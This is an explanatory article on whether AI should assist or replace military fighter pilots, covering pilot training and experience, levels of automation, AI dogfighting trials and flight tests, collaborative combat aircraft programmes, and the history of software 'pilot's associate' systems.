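# Human-machine teaming in military aviation: should AI assist pilots or replace them, and can it make up for missing experience?

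## What does an experienced military pilot know, and what can a machine take over?

In human-machine teaming, a person and an automated system share a mission, each doing part of it and adjusting to the other. In military aviation, the automated system may be a decision aid, which is software that informs or advises a pilot who still chooses and acts, or an autonomous agent, which is software that chooses and carries out actions itself, such as flying an aircraft in a dogfight. Some of this software runs in the pilot's own cockpit, and some flies separate aircraft, such as collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the United States Air Force is developing to fight under the direction of a pilot in a crewed jet.

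Whether such software should assist pilots or replace them depends on what a good pilot contributes. Air forces usually call this "experience", but the word covers several abilities, and a machine may supply only one of them.

### From student to instructor

According to *Hurry Up and Wait*, Lara's (2024) dissertation on the US Air Force's pilot shortage, a future fighter pilot spends about two months in a light propeller aircraft and then roughly a year in undergraduate pilot training. The student earns pilot's wings on a turboprop trainer, moves to a jet trainer and takes a short course in combat manoeuvres. A training unit then teaches the new pilot to operate one particular fighter safely. The pilot joins an operational squadron about three years after selection and needs two to three more years there to become what the service calls an experienced pilot. For the F-16, Lara puts the flying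 costs of the whole process at $8–10 million or more per pilot.

A new pilot in a squadron first qualifies as a wingman, the junior pilot who supports a formation. The next qualification is flight lead, the more experienced pilot who commands the formation. *Are You Experienced?* (Miranda, 2016), a staff-college paper by a US Air Force major, gives 300 hours in the aircraft as the usual minimum for starting the flight-lead course, but the squadron commander picks the candidates and looks for wingmen who have shown tactical skill and could lead others. A new flight lead may command two aircraft or four, depending on the qualification. Fewer go on to become instructors, and some pilots qualify as mission commanders, who direct eight or more aircraft, often of several types. The Air Force's Weapons School in Nevada trains selected instructors in advanced tactics for about half a year, then sends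 them back to their squadrons to teach the other instructors.

The ladder matters to daily operations because fighters fly in pairs of one flight lead and one wingman. An Air Force planner told Air & Space Forces Magazine that inexperienced pilots can fill no more than half the cockpits.

Training flights broaden in scope in the same way as the job. *Absorbing and Developing Qualified Fighter Pilots*, a RAND study (Marken, Taylor and colleagues, 2007), describes the sequence for the F-15C, an air-superiority fighter. A pilot first flies alone, with no opponent, to explore how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre before it goes out of control. One-against-one fights follow, then fights in which two pilots must support each other. Next, pilots in formations of four learn to sort and engage opponents by radar beyond visual range, and then to fight realistic battles against two or more enemies. The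 largest exercises combine several four-aircraft formations in one mission. Each kind of flight relies on the skills learned in simpler ones, so a pilot who still has to think about handling the jet has little attention left for the formation.

### Why flying hours are a rough measure

For decades the Air Force defined an experienced fighter pilot as one with 500 hours in the aircraft, with allowances for earlier flying and, more recently, for simulator time. According to Miranda, researchers looking back at Vietnam found that units with a larger share of experienced aviators did better. That gave the Air Force a reason to track experience, and planners could do it by counting hours.

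Pilots accumulate hours at very different rates, however. Miranda follows three imaginary classmates who fly at the real monthly rates of their units, each with 100 simulator hours that count towards the total. An F-15C pilot in England, flying 14.2 hours a month, becomes "experienced" after 24 months. An F-22 pilot in Alaska, flying 10.5 hours a month, needs more than 33 months, largely because stealth aircraft spend longer in maintenance. An F-16 pilot who deploys to a combat zone flies 31.2 hours a month and needs just over ten months. This doesn't mean the F-16 pilot learns three times as fast as the F-22 pilot. Long patrols over a combat zone can be repetitive, and F-15 pilots told RAND that such flights soon lose their value as training. Miranda also found pilots with between 154 and 494 hours who had already qualified as flight leads but still counted as inexperienced under the rule.

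In 2002 and 2003, RAND tested the hours rule against expert opinion by surveying 40 F-15 instructors and supervisors, 20 of whom responded. Each expert read 20 randomly generated records of fictional pilots and estimated how many more flying hours each pilot needed before taking a staff post and how many practice flights before going to war. For staff posts, the estimates depended on the pilot's earlier assignments and on whether the pilot had risen above wingman. Hours already flown had no detectable effect of their own, although they are so closely correlated with earlier assignments that a regression cannot cleanly separate their effects.

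For combat, the experts gave most weight to what a pilot had done in the previous month. They asked for fewer practice flights if the pilot had recently flown in combat training with two or more aircraft fighting together, or had taken part in large exercises in a high-quality simulator. They asked for slightly more if the pilot had flown on an overseas deployment in the preceding five months. Only 20 experts took part, they were judging hypothetical colleagues, and the training record explained about 36 per cent of the variation in their answers. The results still support RAND's conclusion that hours are "only a rough approximation" of experience.

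The Air Force has since moved in this direction. Lara reports that it dropped a 250-flight requirement for F-16 pilots, who now count as experienced once they qualify as flight leads. The label therefore depends on demonstrated ability and the judgement of the pilot's supervisors.

### What the senior pilot has

A senior pilot differs from a beginner in at least four ways: practised control of the aircraft, a wider view of the battle, judgement drawn from remembered cases, and the authority to make decisions.

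Controlling an aircraft is partly a physical skill. When RAND researchers asked why the Air Force's training command resisted replacing real flights with simulated ones, the reasons included the forces of hard turns, the fear of dying from a mistake, heat, radio traffic and equipment failures. Simulators reproduce these badly or not at all. Practice also lets a pilot fly without effort and attend to something else.

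Researchers call this wider picture situation awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1995, with three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A wingman may perceive a new contact on the radar display, understand that it is a hostile fighter that has turned towards the flight lead, and foresee that it will be within firing range in about a minute. A better sensor helps a pilot who would otherwise miss the contact much more than it helps one who sees the contact but misreads it.

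Squadrons look for these failures after a flight. In *CCA and Pilots*, a podcast episode from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, the former F-15 pilot Ray O'Mara says that in the debrief, pilots compare what they planned with what happened and ask why the two differ. Somebody may have lacked information, misunderstood it or never met such a situation. Sometimes the departure from the plan turns out to have been right.

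The psychologist Gary Klein gave an influential account of how experts use situations they have met before. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about hard decisions and found that they seldom compared one option with another. A commander recognised the fire as a familiar kind, so he knew which signs to watch, what to expect, what goal was sensible and what action usually worked. He then imagined carrying out that action. If it seemed sound he went ahead, and if he foresaw trouble he changed it or considered another. If the fire didn't behave as he expected, he reconsidered what kind of fire it was. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, and it suits air combat because a pilot rarely has time to list options.

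A remembered case can also mislead. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist far more sceptical of intuition, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had good feedback to learn them from. Fighter pilots did not always get such feedback. RAND recounts that before the Air Force fitted its aircraft with tracking pods, the pilot who talked fastest after a practice dogfight was often taken to be the winner. With the pods, the fight could be replayed to show who had shot whom.

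The Air Force also tried to create these memories through training. Analysts of past wars had noticed that a new pilot who survived the first ten missions would probably survive the whole tour, so the Air Force designed the Red Flag exercises in Nevada to provide those ten missions in peacetime. The pattern does not prove that pilots learned to survive by flying the early missions, because better pilots were also more likely to survive them.

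Authority is unlike the other three because an organisation grants it. A pilot qualified to lead two aircraft may be capable of leading four, but cannot do so until the squadron approves. A flight lead can order other pilots to turn, climb or hold their fire, and even an excellent display and good advice do not give a wingman that power.

### What a machine can do

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American civil aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human formerly performed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already made that idea more precise by separating four functions, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. Earlier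 scales tended to give a whole system a single level of automation, which obscures cases where a machine does nearly all of the gathering and none of the choosing.

The autopilot is the oldest familiar example. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser in 1914, and O'Mara starts with an autopilot on a Ford Tri-Motor airliner in 1927. It did only the basic flying, but it freed the pilot to attend to something else. In O'Mara's example, a pilot who can manage 15 tasks does all of them badly when a sixteenth arrives, but if a machine takes the first five, the pilot can work on the sixth to the twentieth.

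Sensor fusion, used in recent fighters such as the F-35, automates another part of the pilot's work. In older jets, the pilot adjusted each sensor by hand and combined the results mentally. Newer ones merge the readings into a single picture, which Heather Penney, a former fighter pilot who hosts the Mitchell Institute podcast, describes as much easier to interpret. The machine gathers the data and does much of the interpretation, and the pilot decides how to respond.

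Military writers often describe the human's role by its place in a loop of decision and action. A human *in* the loop must approve each action, a human *on* the loop watches and can stop it, and a human *out of* the loop does neither. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, give ground-based air defences in automatic mode as an example of on-the-loop control, since the system responds to a threat by itself while an operator supervises and can abort. They also describe the Patriot missile battery, which was nominally an in-the-loop system but became, in effect, fully autonomous in a series of friendly-fire incidents because its operators trusted it so much. This was automation bias, the habit of following a machine when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

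The loop terms also don't describe how the human came to know the situation. A pilot who must approve every shot is in the loop even if software gathered and interpreted all the information the pilot bases that decision on.

### One missile warning

Suppose two fighters are crossing a valley at low level when a soldier fires a heat-seeking missile at the wingman. Sensors on the wingman's aircraft detect the flash of the rocket motor. Software compares the flash with stored examples, rules out a ground fire or a reflection, and estimates the missile's direction. It selects a pattern of flares to draw the missile away, and a dispenser ejects them. The machine has gathered information, interpreted it, chosen a response and carried it out. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a similar chain in electronic warfare, from detecting and classifying a signal to predicting the enemy's tactics and carrying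 out a countermeasure. They expect AI to automate decisions throughout that chain.

Many flare dispensers have more than one setting. On semi-automatic, the system recommends flares and waits for the pilot to press a button, so the pilot is in the loop. On automatic, it releases them unless the pilot intervenes, which is nominally on-the-loop control. But a missile fired from three kilometres away may arrive in about five seconds. If the system releases the flares before the pilot has understood the warning, the pilot is out of the loop for that action.

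The flares are only part of the response. The wingman must also turn hard close to the ground, which takes practised control, and foresee whether the turn leads into the hillside or across the flight lead's path. A senior pilot may recognise the type of attack and expect a second launcher further up the valley because an earlier ambush had one there. The flight lead must then decide whether the pair continues, takes another route or goes home. That decision requires authority over the other aircraft and a judgement of how much the mission matters, and the missile-warning system has neither.

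"Assist" and "replace" are therefore the ends of a scale, and one aircraft can sit at several points on it at once:

| Task | Gathering | Interpreting | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a height | Machine | Machine | Machine, within the pilot's setting | Machine |
| Engaging aircraft with a fused display | Machine | Mostly machine | Pilot | Pilot, through the aircraft's systems |
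| Releasing flares on automatic | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the pilot stops it |
| Turning the formation back | Both | Mostly pilot | Flight lead | Pilots |

Moving a task along the scale also changes what the pilot still has to do. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can impose new demands for coordination. O'Mara met such demands while running weapons tests that mixed crewed aircraft with older drones. A human pilot told to meet at a certain point knows, without being told, to start the engine, taxi, take off and not crash on the way. Engineers had to build that adaptability into the drone, and the people around it had to coordinate whatever the engineers left out.

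## How strong is the case for taking the pilot out of the aircraft?

The drones in O'Mara's weapons tests depended heavily on the people around them, but some air-force leaders expect uncrewed jets to take over much of the flying and fighting that pilots now do. In November 2026 Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), wrote in The Telegraph that the service's next fighter is "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build". He meant Tempest, a stealth aircraft that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing for service from 2035. AVweb, an aviation news site, quotes him as adding that this was "not because people will become less important, quite the opposite".

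People can still have a role in combat when there is no pilot in the aircraft. A crew on the ground already controls the RAF's Protector drone by satellite link. But an enemy can jam such a link, and the delay in the signal is too long for a dogfight, so advocates of uncrewed fighters want an autonomous agent on board to do the flying. Smyth would hand the agent control of the aircraft, along with some of the awareness and judgement that a senior pilot has. People would keep the authority to direct the machines and set their limits, and would answer for what the machines do.

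### The arguments for an empty cockpit

The simplest argument is that an uncrewed aircraft has no crew to lose. LBC's *RAF chief admits next generation of manned planes could be UK's last* quotes Smyth as wanting machines to take on "the most dangerous tasks instead of humans". The Bulgarian news report *Следващият изтребител на Великобритания може да е последният пилотиран самолет на ВВС* (Vesti.bg) says he recalled a Second World War doctrine of spending steel rather than flesh, and proposed that air forces now spend autonomy. An air force that loses a pilot also loses years of training, which by Lara's figures cost $8–10 million or more for the F-16. General Atomics, one of the two makers of the US Air Force's first collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), lost a prototype in a crash in 2026. No pilot was at risk, and 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics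 et du FQ-44* (2026) reports that test flights paused and later resumed.

A pilot's body also limits what an aircraft can do. Hard turns drive blood away from the brain, and even a trained pilot in a pressure suit can withstand about nine times the force of gravity (9G) only briefly. According to Vesti.bg's report of Smyth's column, AI doesn't black out under such forces or tire at the end of a ten-hour mission. Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said at a discussion in July 2026 that AI is never afraid, according to Military Times.

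Flight trials have so far shown little of this physical advantage because they have carried a human. When Kendall rode in an AI-flown fighter in 2024, the manoeuvres reached 5G. King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that engineers planned to keep even aggressive manoeuvres within the pilot's physical limits in a later group of test aircraft, the VENOM programme's F-16s.

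Computers also react faster than people. Kendall said the two aircraft in his dogfight lost height as they turned, until they reached an artificial floor of 10,000 feet that stood in for the ground. The AI pulled up the moment it touched the floor and went straight back into the fight. A human pilot has to notice the height while also watching the opponent. Speed matters most when the sensors make the right response clear, as with a missile a few seconds away, and much less when a radar contact might be either an enemy or an airliner.

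The cost argument is that an air force could buy more aircraft for the same money and accept losing some of them. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* repeats an estimate that a drone wingman would cost a third as much as a conventional fighter to build and operate, without naming its source. The Air Force has not disclosed the price of its first production aircraft. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors, cites an estimate by the trade publisher Shephard Media that the first 150 will cost around $4.5 billion to buy, or $30 million each. Including development, the estimate is $8.9 billion, or nearly $60 million each.

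An F-35A costs roughly $80–100 million, excluding its own development, so the lower figure is consistent with the claim that a drone costs a third as much. But the two aircraft are not equivalent, and a commander will send the cheaper one into more dangerous places. If the enemy shoots down three drones for every crewed fighter it would have shot down on the same task, using drones still saves pilots' lives but no longer saves money on aircraft.

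An air force can copy software, an advantage that no training system can match. A human wingman takes years to train and can't transfer that skill to the next recruit. Once an agent has learned a manoeuvre, engineers can load it into every compatible aircraft. The US Air Force has built its CCA programme around this possibility, with government-owned technical standards that let software move between aircraft. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that by February the service had run government-owned autonomy software on prototypes from both manufacturers.

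Copying an AI agent also copies its weaknesses. Human pilots who trained in the same squadron still make different mistakes, but identical agents would make the same ones. An opponent who found a trick that beat one agent could use it against the whole fleet until engineers changed the software.

The last argument is that rivals may field AI-controlled aircraft. Pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California knew that they might be training their replacements, but they also said they would not want to face an enemy with such aircraft if the United States had none (Fortune, 2024). This is a reason to develop the technology, but it is not evidence that it is good enough to fight without a crew.

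### Fifty years in fourteen days

In an October speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, Smyth said that AI had gathered the equivalent of 50 years of human air-combat experience in 14 days of simulation, according to Proto Thema's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στο πηδάλιο*, a Greek press report. HeadTopics' *RAF Air Chief Marshal Predicts End of Crewed Fighters*, a news aggregator's summary, repeats the claim. Neither account identifies the software, the simulator or the kind of combat simulated.

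The meaning of the figure depends on what Smyth counted as a year. If he meant calendar years, the simulation ran at about 1,300 times real time. But pilots spend most of a year on the ground, and he may have meant only their flying time. Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* gives 200 to 250 flying hours as a good year for an American fighter pilot. Fifty such years come to 10,000 to 12,500 hours, which a computer could simulate in 14 days at only 30 to 37 times real time. Both rates are plausible, since a computer can run many fights at once. Lockheed Martin's *AI Fight Club* similarly claims that the manufacturer's own team and others ran "the equivalent of 114 years' worth of tests" in a month.

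A total of simulated years, like a total of flying hours, doesn't show what kind of flying was done. An agent that repeats one kind of duel for 50 years has experience only of that duel. It should know it extremely well, because a simulator supplies the regular patterns and good feedback that Klein and Kahneman called for, thousands of times a day. However, its programmers chose those patterns. If the simulated missile turns more slowly than the real one, the agent will learn very thoroughly how to dodge the simulated missile but may not be able to dodge the real one.

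Training in simulation therefore does not show whether the skill carries over to a real aircraft or how much of a pilot's work it covers. The British government's plans depend on the answers. According to AVweb's summary of the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, crewed fighters will remain central to Britain's air defence until AI and autonomous systems are capable and reliable enough.

### From simulated duels to modified fighters

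The AlphaDogfight Trials made this research famous in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to write agents that fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winning agent, from the small American company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 weapons instructor, callsign Banger, in a simulator, with both sides limited to guns. Artificial Weapons' *The Setup*, an anonymous online history of air-combat AI, gives the score as 5–0 to the machine.

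The agent had advantages that it would not have had in the air. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position and movement, so it never had to search for him or work out whether he was hostile. It also favoured head-on gun attacks, which carry no risk of death in a simulator. American training rules forbid them because the aircraft might collide, so a human instructor has spent a career avoiding them.

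DARPA and the Air Force moved the work into a real aircraft in December 2022. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the Air Force Test Pilot School now also uses it to test AI. In September 2023 an AI agent flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with humans aboard the X-62A who could take control. The military called the test a success but did not say who won, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*. By May 2024 there had been about two dozen similar flights, and Fortune reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, though that is not an overall win rate.

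Kendall took the front seat on 2 May 2024. The flight lasted about an hour, and neither he nor the safety pilot behind him flew the aircraft by hand, according to Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force’s top leader in a dogfight*. Kendall pressed a button on the control stick to start the automation in ten or a dozen set situations, and he watched three versions of the software. The two aircraft fought with simulated cannon and short-range missiles. Sandboxx quotes Kendall as saying "It was roughly an even fight" against a pilot with "two or three thousand hours" of experience. He said the automation would have done better against a less experienced pilot, but that the technology was not quite ready.

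Kendall's account is the best-known evidence that AI can match an experienced fighter pilot in a real aircraft, but it is weak. He flew as a passenger, had done his own military service in the Army, and led the organisation that ran the programme. He gave no score and did not explain how the software got its opponent's position. By July 2026 he had come to describe the even fight as proof that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least". His remark about less experienced pilots was a prediction, since he had not watched the agent fight one. It also concerned AI fighting against a novice rather than helping one.

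In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence-software company Helsing tested an AI agent on a task closer to modern air combat, fighting an opponent beyond visual range. On three flights in late May and early June, Helsing's agent, Centaur, took control of a Gripen E fighter, manoeuvred for a missile shot and cued the pilot to fire. On the last flight the opponent was a real aircraft, an older Gripen D. A pilot was aboard the Gripen E throughout and could take over. This account comes from the two companies, which called the test successful but gave no tally of wins and losses in their announcement.

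Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School also tested the X-62A against simulated missiles in a project called Have Remy. Students at the school defined the scenario, which called for sharp manoeuvres at the edge of what the aircraft can do. Engineers trained AI agents on billions of simulated missions in a matter of hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). They picked the best performers for flight tests over Edwards. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that pilots took the aircraft up, handed control to the AI with a tablet computer and stood by to take it back.

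Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points (separate planned conditions flown) and "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that the agent flew the real jet much as it had flown the simulated one. That is an achievement, because air, sensors and control surfaces never behave exactly as a model predicts. The company also says that its engineers could reproduce an in-flight fault in simulation, correct it and send new software to the aircraft within hours. But it does not report how often the aircraft would have survived, and even an agent that transferred perfectly could be hit if the missile model was wrong.

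The newest trials use standard F-16s from the Air Force's fleet instead of the one-of-a-kind X-62A. Under the VENOM program (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), engineers add an automatic throttle and a link to the flight controls and sensors, so a pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. The modified jets began flying in June 2026, and an AI agent controlled one in the air in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. A test pilot was aboard to monitor the agent and could stop it. Neither the Air Force nor DARPA described an opponent, so these flights show that the equipment works and that an agent can fly the aircraft, but not whether it can fight.

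### What a won dogfight leaves out

Close-range manoeuvring now makes up only about 3 per cent of a fighter squadron's annual training, down from as much as 15 per cent in the late 1980s, according to *Buying Time & Space*, an article published in the Australian defence magazine ADBR in the year of the AlphaDogfight trials. Most training hours go to finding and attacking aircraft beyond visual range, and a visual dogfight usually means that something has gone wrong at that earlier stage. The trials therefore compared what may be the machine's best skill with one that its human opponents seldom practise.

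The organisers of a dogfight trial also make most of the hard decisions before it begins, including who the enemy is, where each aircraft starts and what counts as winning. On patrol, a pilot who sees an unidentified aircraft on radar 80 kilometres away must work out whether it is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. Chasing it may leave a tanker unprotected or use the fuel needed to get home, and the contact may be a decoy sent to lure the pilot into doing so. The pilot needs the dogfighting skill that AlphaDogfight tested only after settling these questions, and only if long-range missiles fail.

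These decisions are also harder to teach to a machine. Developers commonly train air-combat agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and is rewarded for good results. In a duel, the obvious approach is to reward the program for hitting the opponent and avoiding being hit. There is no equally simple way to score a correct decision to turn back, because the disaster it prevents never happens. Designers can write rewards for fuel, risk and the value of a target, but they are then making much of the judgement themselves, in advance.

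Short trials provide little evidence of reliability. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives a reasonable upper limit on the failure rate after an unbroken run of successes. After five wins in five, as in AlphaDogfight, the rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. After 100 successes in 100 attempts, it could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Lockheed Martin has not claimed that Have Remy's agents succeeded every time. A 3 per cent failure rate might still be better than a human pilot would manage against the same missiles, but to find out, testers would have to put human pilots through the same attempts and publish both results.

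Supporters of replacement can fairly answer that later tests keep overcoming the limits of earlier ones. AlphaDogfight used no real aircraft, but a little over two years later AI was flying one, the X-62A. The X-62A's early dogfights were at close range, and Centaur then flew against a distant opponent. VENOM adds the sensors of a standard fighter. King reports that by April 2025 VENOM's agents had progressed in simulation from one-against-one to two-against-two fights, both within and beyond visual range, and that engineers could run a single scenario 1,000 times to study how the agents' decisions varied. Lockheed Martin has held virtual four-against-four battles between agents from five teams. Human F-15C pilots go through much the same progression in training.

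The comparison with human training helps the supporters' case, but it also indicates how much remains to be done. AI has reached the more advanced stages mainly in simulation, and much of the published account comes from the software's makers. DARPA is more cautious about its own work than some commentators are. In DARPA (2026), Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the agency's next air-combat programme, wrote of AI's potential beyond visual range but added that "many hard questions remain" about its performance and trustworthiness in real war. That programme will use the VENOM aircraft to study long-range combat between several aircraft.

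The trials so far show that an autonomous agent can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres and, on the accounts available, hold its own against good pilots at close range. People often conclude more than that, but in every trial in a real fighter, a human was aboard while the machine took over one part of the flight. An air force could use such an agent in a crewed jet, as an emergency system that takes control to dodge a missile and then gives it back. The results support that arrangement at least as well as they support removing the pilot, which would also mean replacing the pilot for the rest of the mission.

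### A pilot in charge of uncrewed jets

Air forces are buying CCA without waiting for an agent that can manage a whole mission, and are leaving the decisions about the mission to a pilot in a crewed jet nearby. In an earlier speech reported by Forces News, Smyth described a Tempest pilot assigning tasks to several such aircraft and said this was about "amplifying" pilots, not replacing them. Britain has named its own programme Storm Fighter, according to Defence Online, and intends the uncrewed jets to fly beside the Typhoon, the F-35 and eventually Tempest. Smyth expects uncrewed fighters to begin flying in British airspace in 2027.

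The United States is further along. The Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril in 2024 to build the first batch of CCA, and their prototypes flew in August and October 2025. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production as the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, now named Vengeance and Fury. It expects to have more than 150 by the end of the decade, wants 500 ready for combat by 2032 and plans an eventual fleet of 1,000. For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy the aircraft, the first such request, and about $1.37 billion for further development. Defense Daily's *More Than 20 Companies In The Running For CCA, Increment 2* reports that the service had picked nine companies for early work on a second batch.

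These are orders and targets, and the software that will fly the aircraft, which matters most to the argument, is unfinished. The Air Force buys it separately from the aircraft. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) began with the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force expects to choose one main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the jets, and will pay the full licence fee only for software that provides a useful combat capability.

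In July 2026 a YFQ-44A, the prototype of the Fury, fired a real AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The target existed only as data, so the test demonstrated the firing sequence but not a hit. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The same announcement quotes a general as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set by a pilot. The two statements are compatible if the human approves each shot and the aircraft handles the steps that follow, but they would be harder to reconcile if the pilot approved a set of conditions in advance and the aircraft chose when to fire.

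The Air Force has paired pilots with drones in stages. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stood in for a CCA. The flight worked, but according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, a company executive admitted that managing a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is very hard. For a second test in February 2026, engineers installed government software and a new pilot interface in the F-22, and the pilot sent the drone on patrols and against simulated threats.

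The first flight with a purpose-built aircraft came in October 2026. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A and that the drone's software worked out how to carry them out during manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the pilot directed a single drone, and the Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, combat tasks or software details. The accounts give no measure of how well the drone performed or how much of the pilot's attention it took, and a test with one drone is weak evidence of how many a pilot can supervise.

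This arrangement keeps several of the advantages that Smyth claims for uncrewed aircraft. The drone has no crew to lose, costs less than a fighter and can run the same software as every other drone of its type. Its commander can supply the judgement that the dogfight trials did not test, such as whether to engage at all. However, the fighter pilot has to manage a second aircraft, and the pair depends on a radio link. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and lost communications among the problems that the programme still has to test. If a drone goes home when it loses contact with its pilot, the enemy can remove it from the fight by jamming the link. If it carries on, it must make the decisions that the Air Force wanted to leave to the pilot.

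## What is the argument that AI can make up for missing experience?

A pilot who directs drones while flying a fighter needs attention to spare. The usual argument for AI in the cockpit is that it takes over routine tasks so that the pilot can focus on the larger picture, as in O'Mara's example of the overloaded pilot. On the Mitchell Institute podcast, he admits that "routine" is a loose word, because the tasks machines take over keep getting more complex, but he insists that "we're actually not trying to replace humans".

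Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, proposes choosing which tasks to hand to AI by separating how complex a task is from how much mental work it takes. People handle complexity less well as they get busier, while a computer's performance does not depend on how busy it is. The best tasks to hand over are therefore simple ones that take a lot of work.

His example is four fighters defending something valuable, with at least two of them on guard at all times, when their tanker moves. Suppose the tanker was ten minutes away and is now twenty, and a pair of fighters takes ten minutes to refuel. Before the move, the first pair needed 30 minutes to refuel and return, and the second pair then needed ten minutes to reach the tanker, so the first pair had to leave while the second still had 40 minutes of fuel, not counting reserves. After the move, the first pair has to leave while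 the second still has 70 minutes of fuel. If every aircraft has an hour of fuel left, the first pair should have left ten minutes ago. The arithmetic is easy, but a pilot who is also watching for attackers may use a rule of thumb instead.

Handing tasks to AI could help any pilot, but it should relieve beginners more, because they still have to think about handling the jet and so run out of attention sooner. However, the benefit depends on what the pilot can do with the freed attention. A flight lead may use a spare minute to improve the plan, while a new wingman may only feel less rushed.

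### From the Pilot's Associate to a virtual second-seater

The idea of a software crew member dates back to at least 1983, when DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large research programme. DARPA promoted it to politicians with three military applications, including the Pilot's Associate. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, planners wanted a "virtual crew member" that would fit in a fighter, help to make and revise plans, and understand spoken commands. Some people compared it to R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, though others in the military disliked the comparison.

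Engineers planned to build it from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The simplest rules give an action to take when a certain condition holds. Lizza (1991), who managed the programme for the Air Force for much of its life, describes two assessors, two planners and an interface with the pilot. The assessors interpreted information, one about events outside the aircraft and the other about the aircraft itself. The planners proposed choices, one for tactics and the other for the mission as a whole. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), an engineering paper from the middle of the project, gives the system's purpose as enhancing the pilot's situation awareness.

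In 1986 DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft for a version that would help with attacks on ground targets, and $13.2 million to Lockheed for one that would help with air combat. Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it took 180 minutes to do computing that needed to be done in 30. The developers had expected this and were counting on faster computers. After a second demonstration in November 1989, in which the software also reasoned from less perfect sensor data, the Air Force moved the project towards combat conditions. Engineers never finished it, and its fate became clear around 1991, according to Good Science Project.

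The US Army continued the idea in helicopters with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, defines an associate as a set of aids that together behave like a capable human. It can do roughly the same range of tasks as a human expert, generally follows its human colleague's lead but takes the initiative when necessary, and coordinates its work with other ongoing activities.

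The helicopter's software tried to infer what the crew was doing. If the pilots began to weave and swing their weapons round, it could conclude that someone was shooting at them, even if the sensors had detected nothing. It then removed navigation symbols from the map, added threat symbols and zoomed in on the danger. Four small buttons showed the crew what the software had inferred and let them correct it. In effect, the designers had written down what an experienced crew would want to look at next. They could do so because, as Miller explains, the Army trains its pilots in procedures worked out in exhaustive detail. The inference would be much harder if an enemy did something nobody had planned for.

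Christopher Bassler of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American defence think tank, revived the idea after the AlphaDogfight Trials. In CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, he proposes AI as a "virtual second-seater" and rejects it as a replacement for the pilot. In a two-seat fighter, the person in the back seat usually runs the sensors and weapons. Bassler would instead have the AI navigate and fly while the human concentrates on the weapons and directs other aircraft. The pilot would become part platoon leader and part air battle manager, the officer who watches the wider air picture and directs aircraft by radio.

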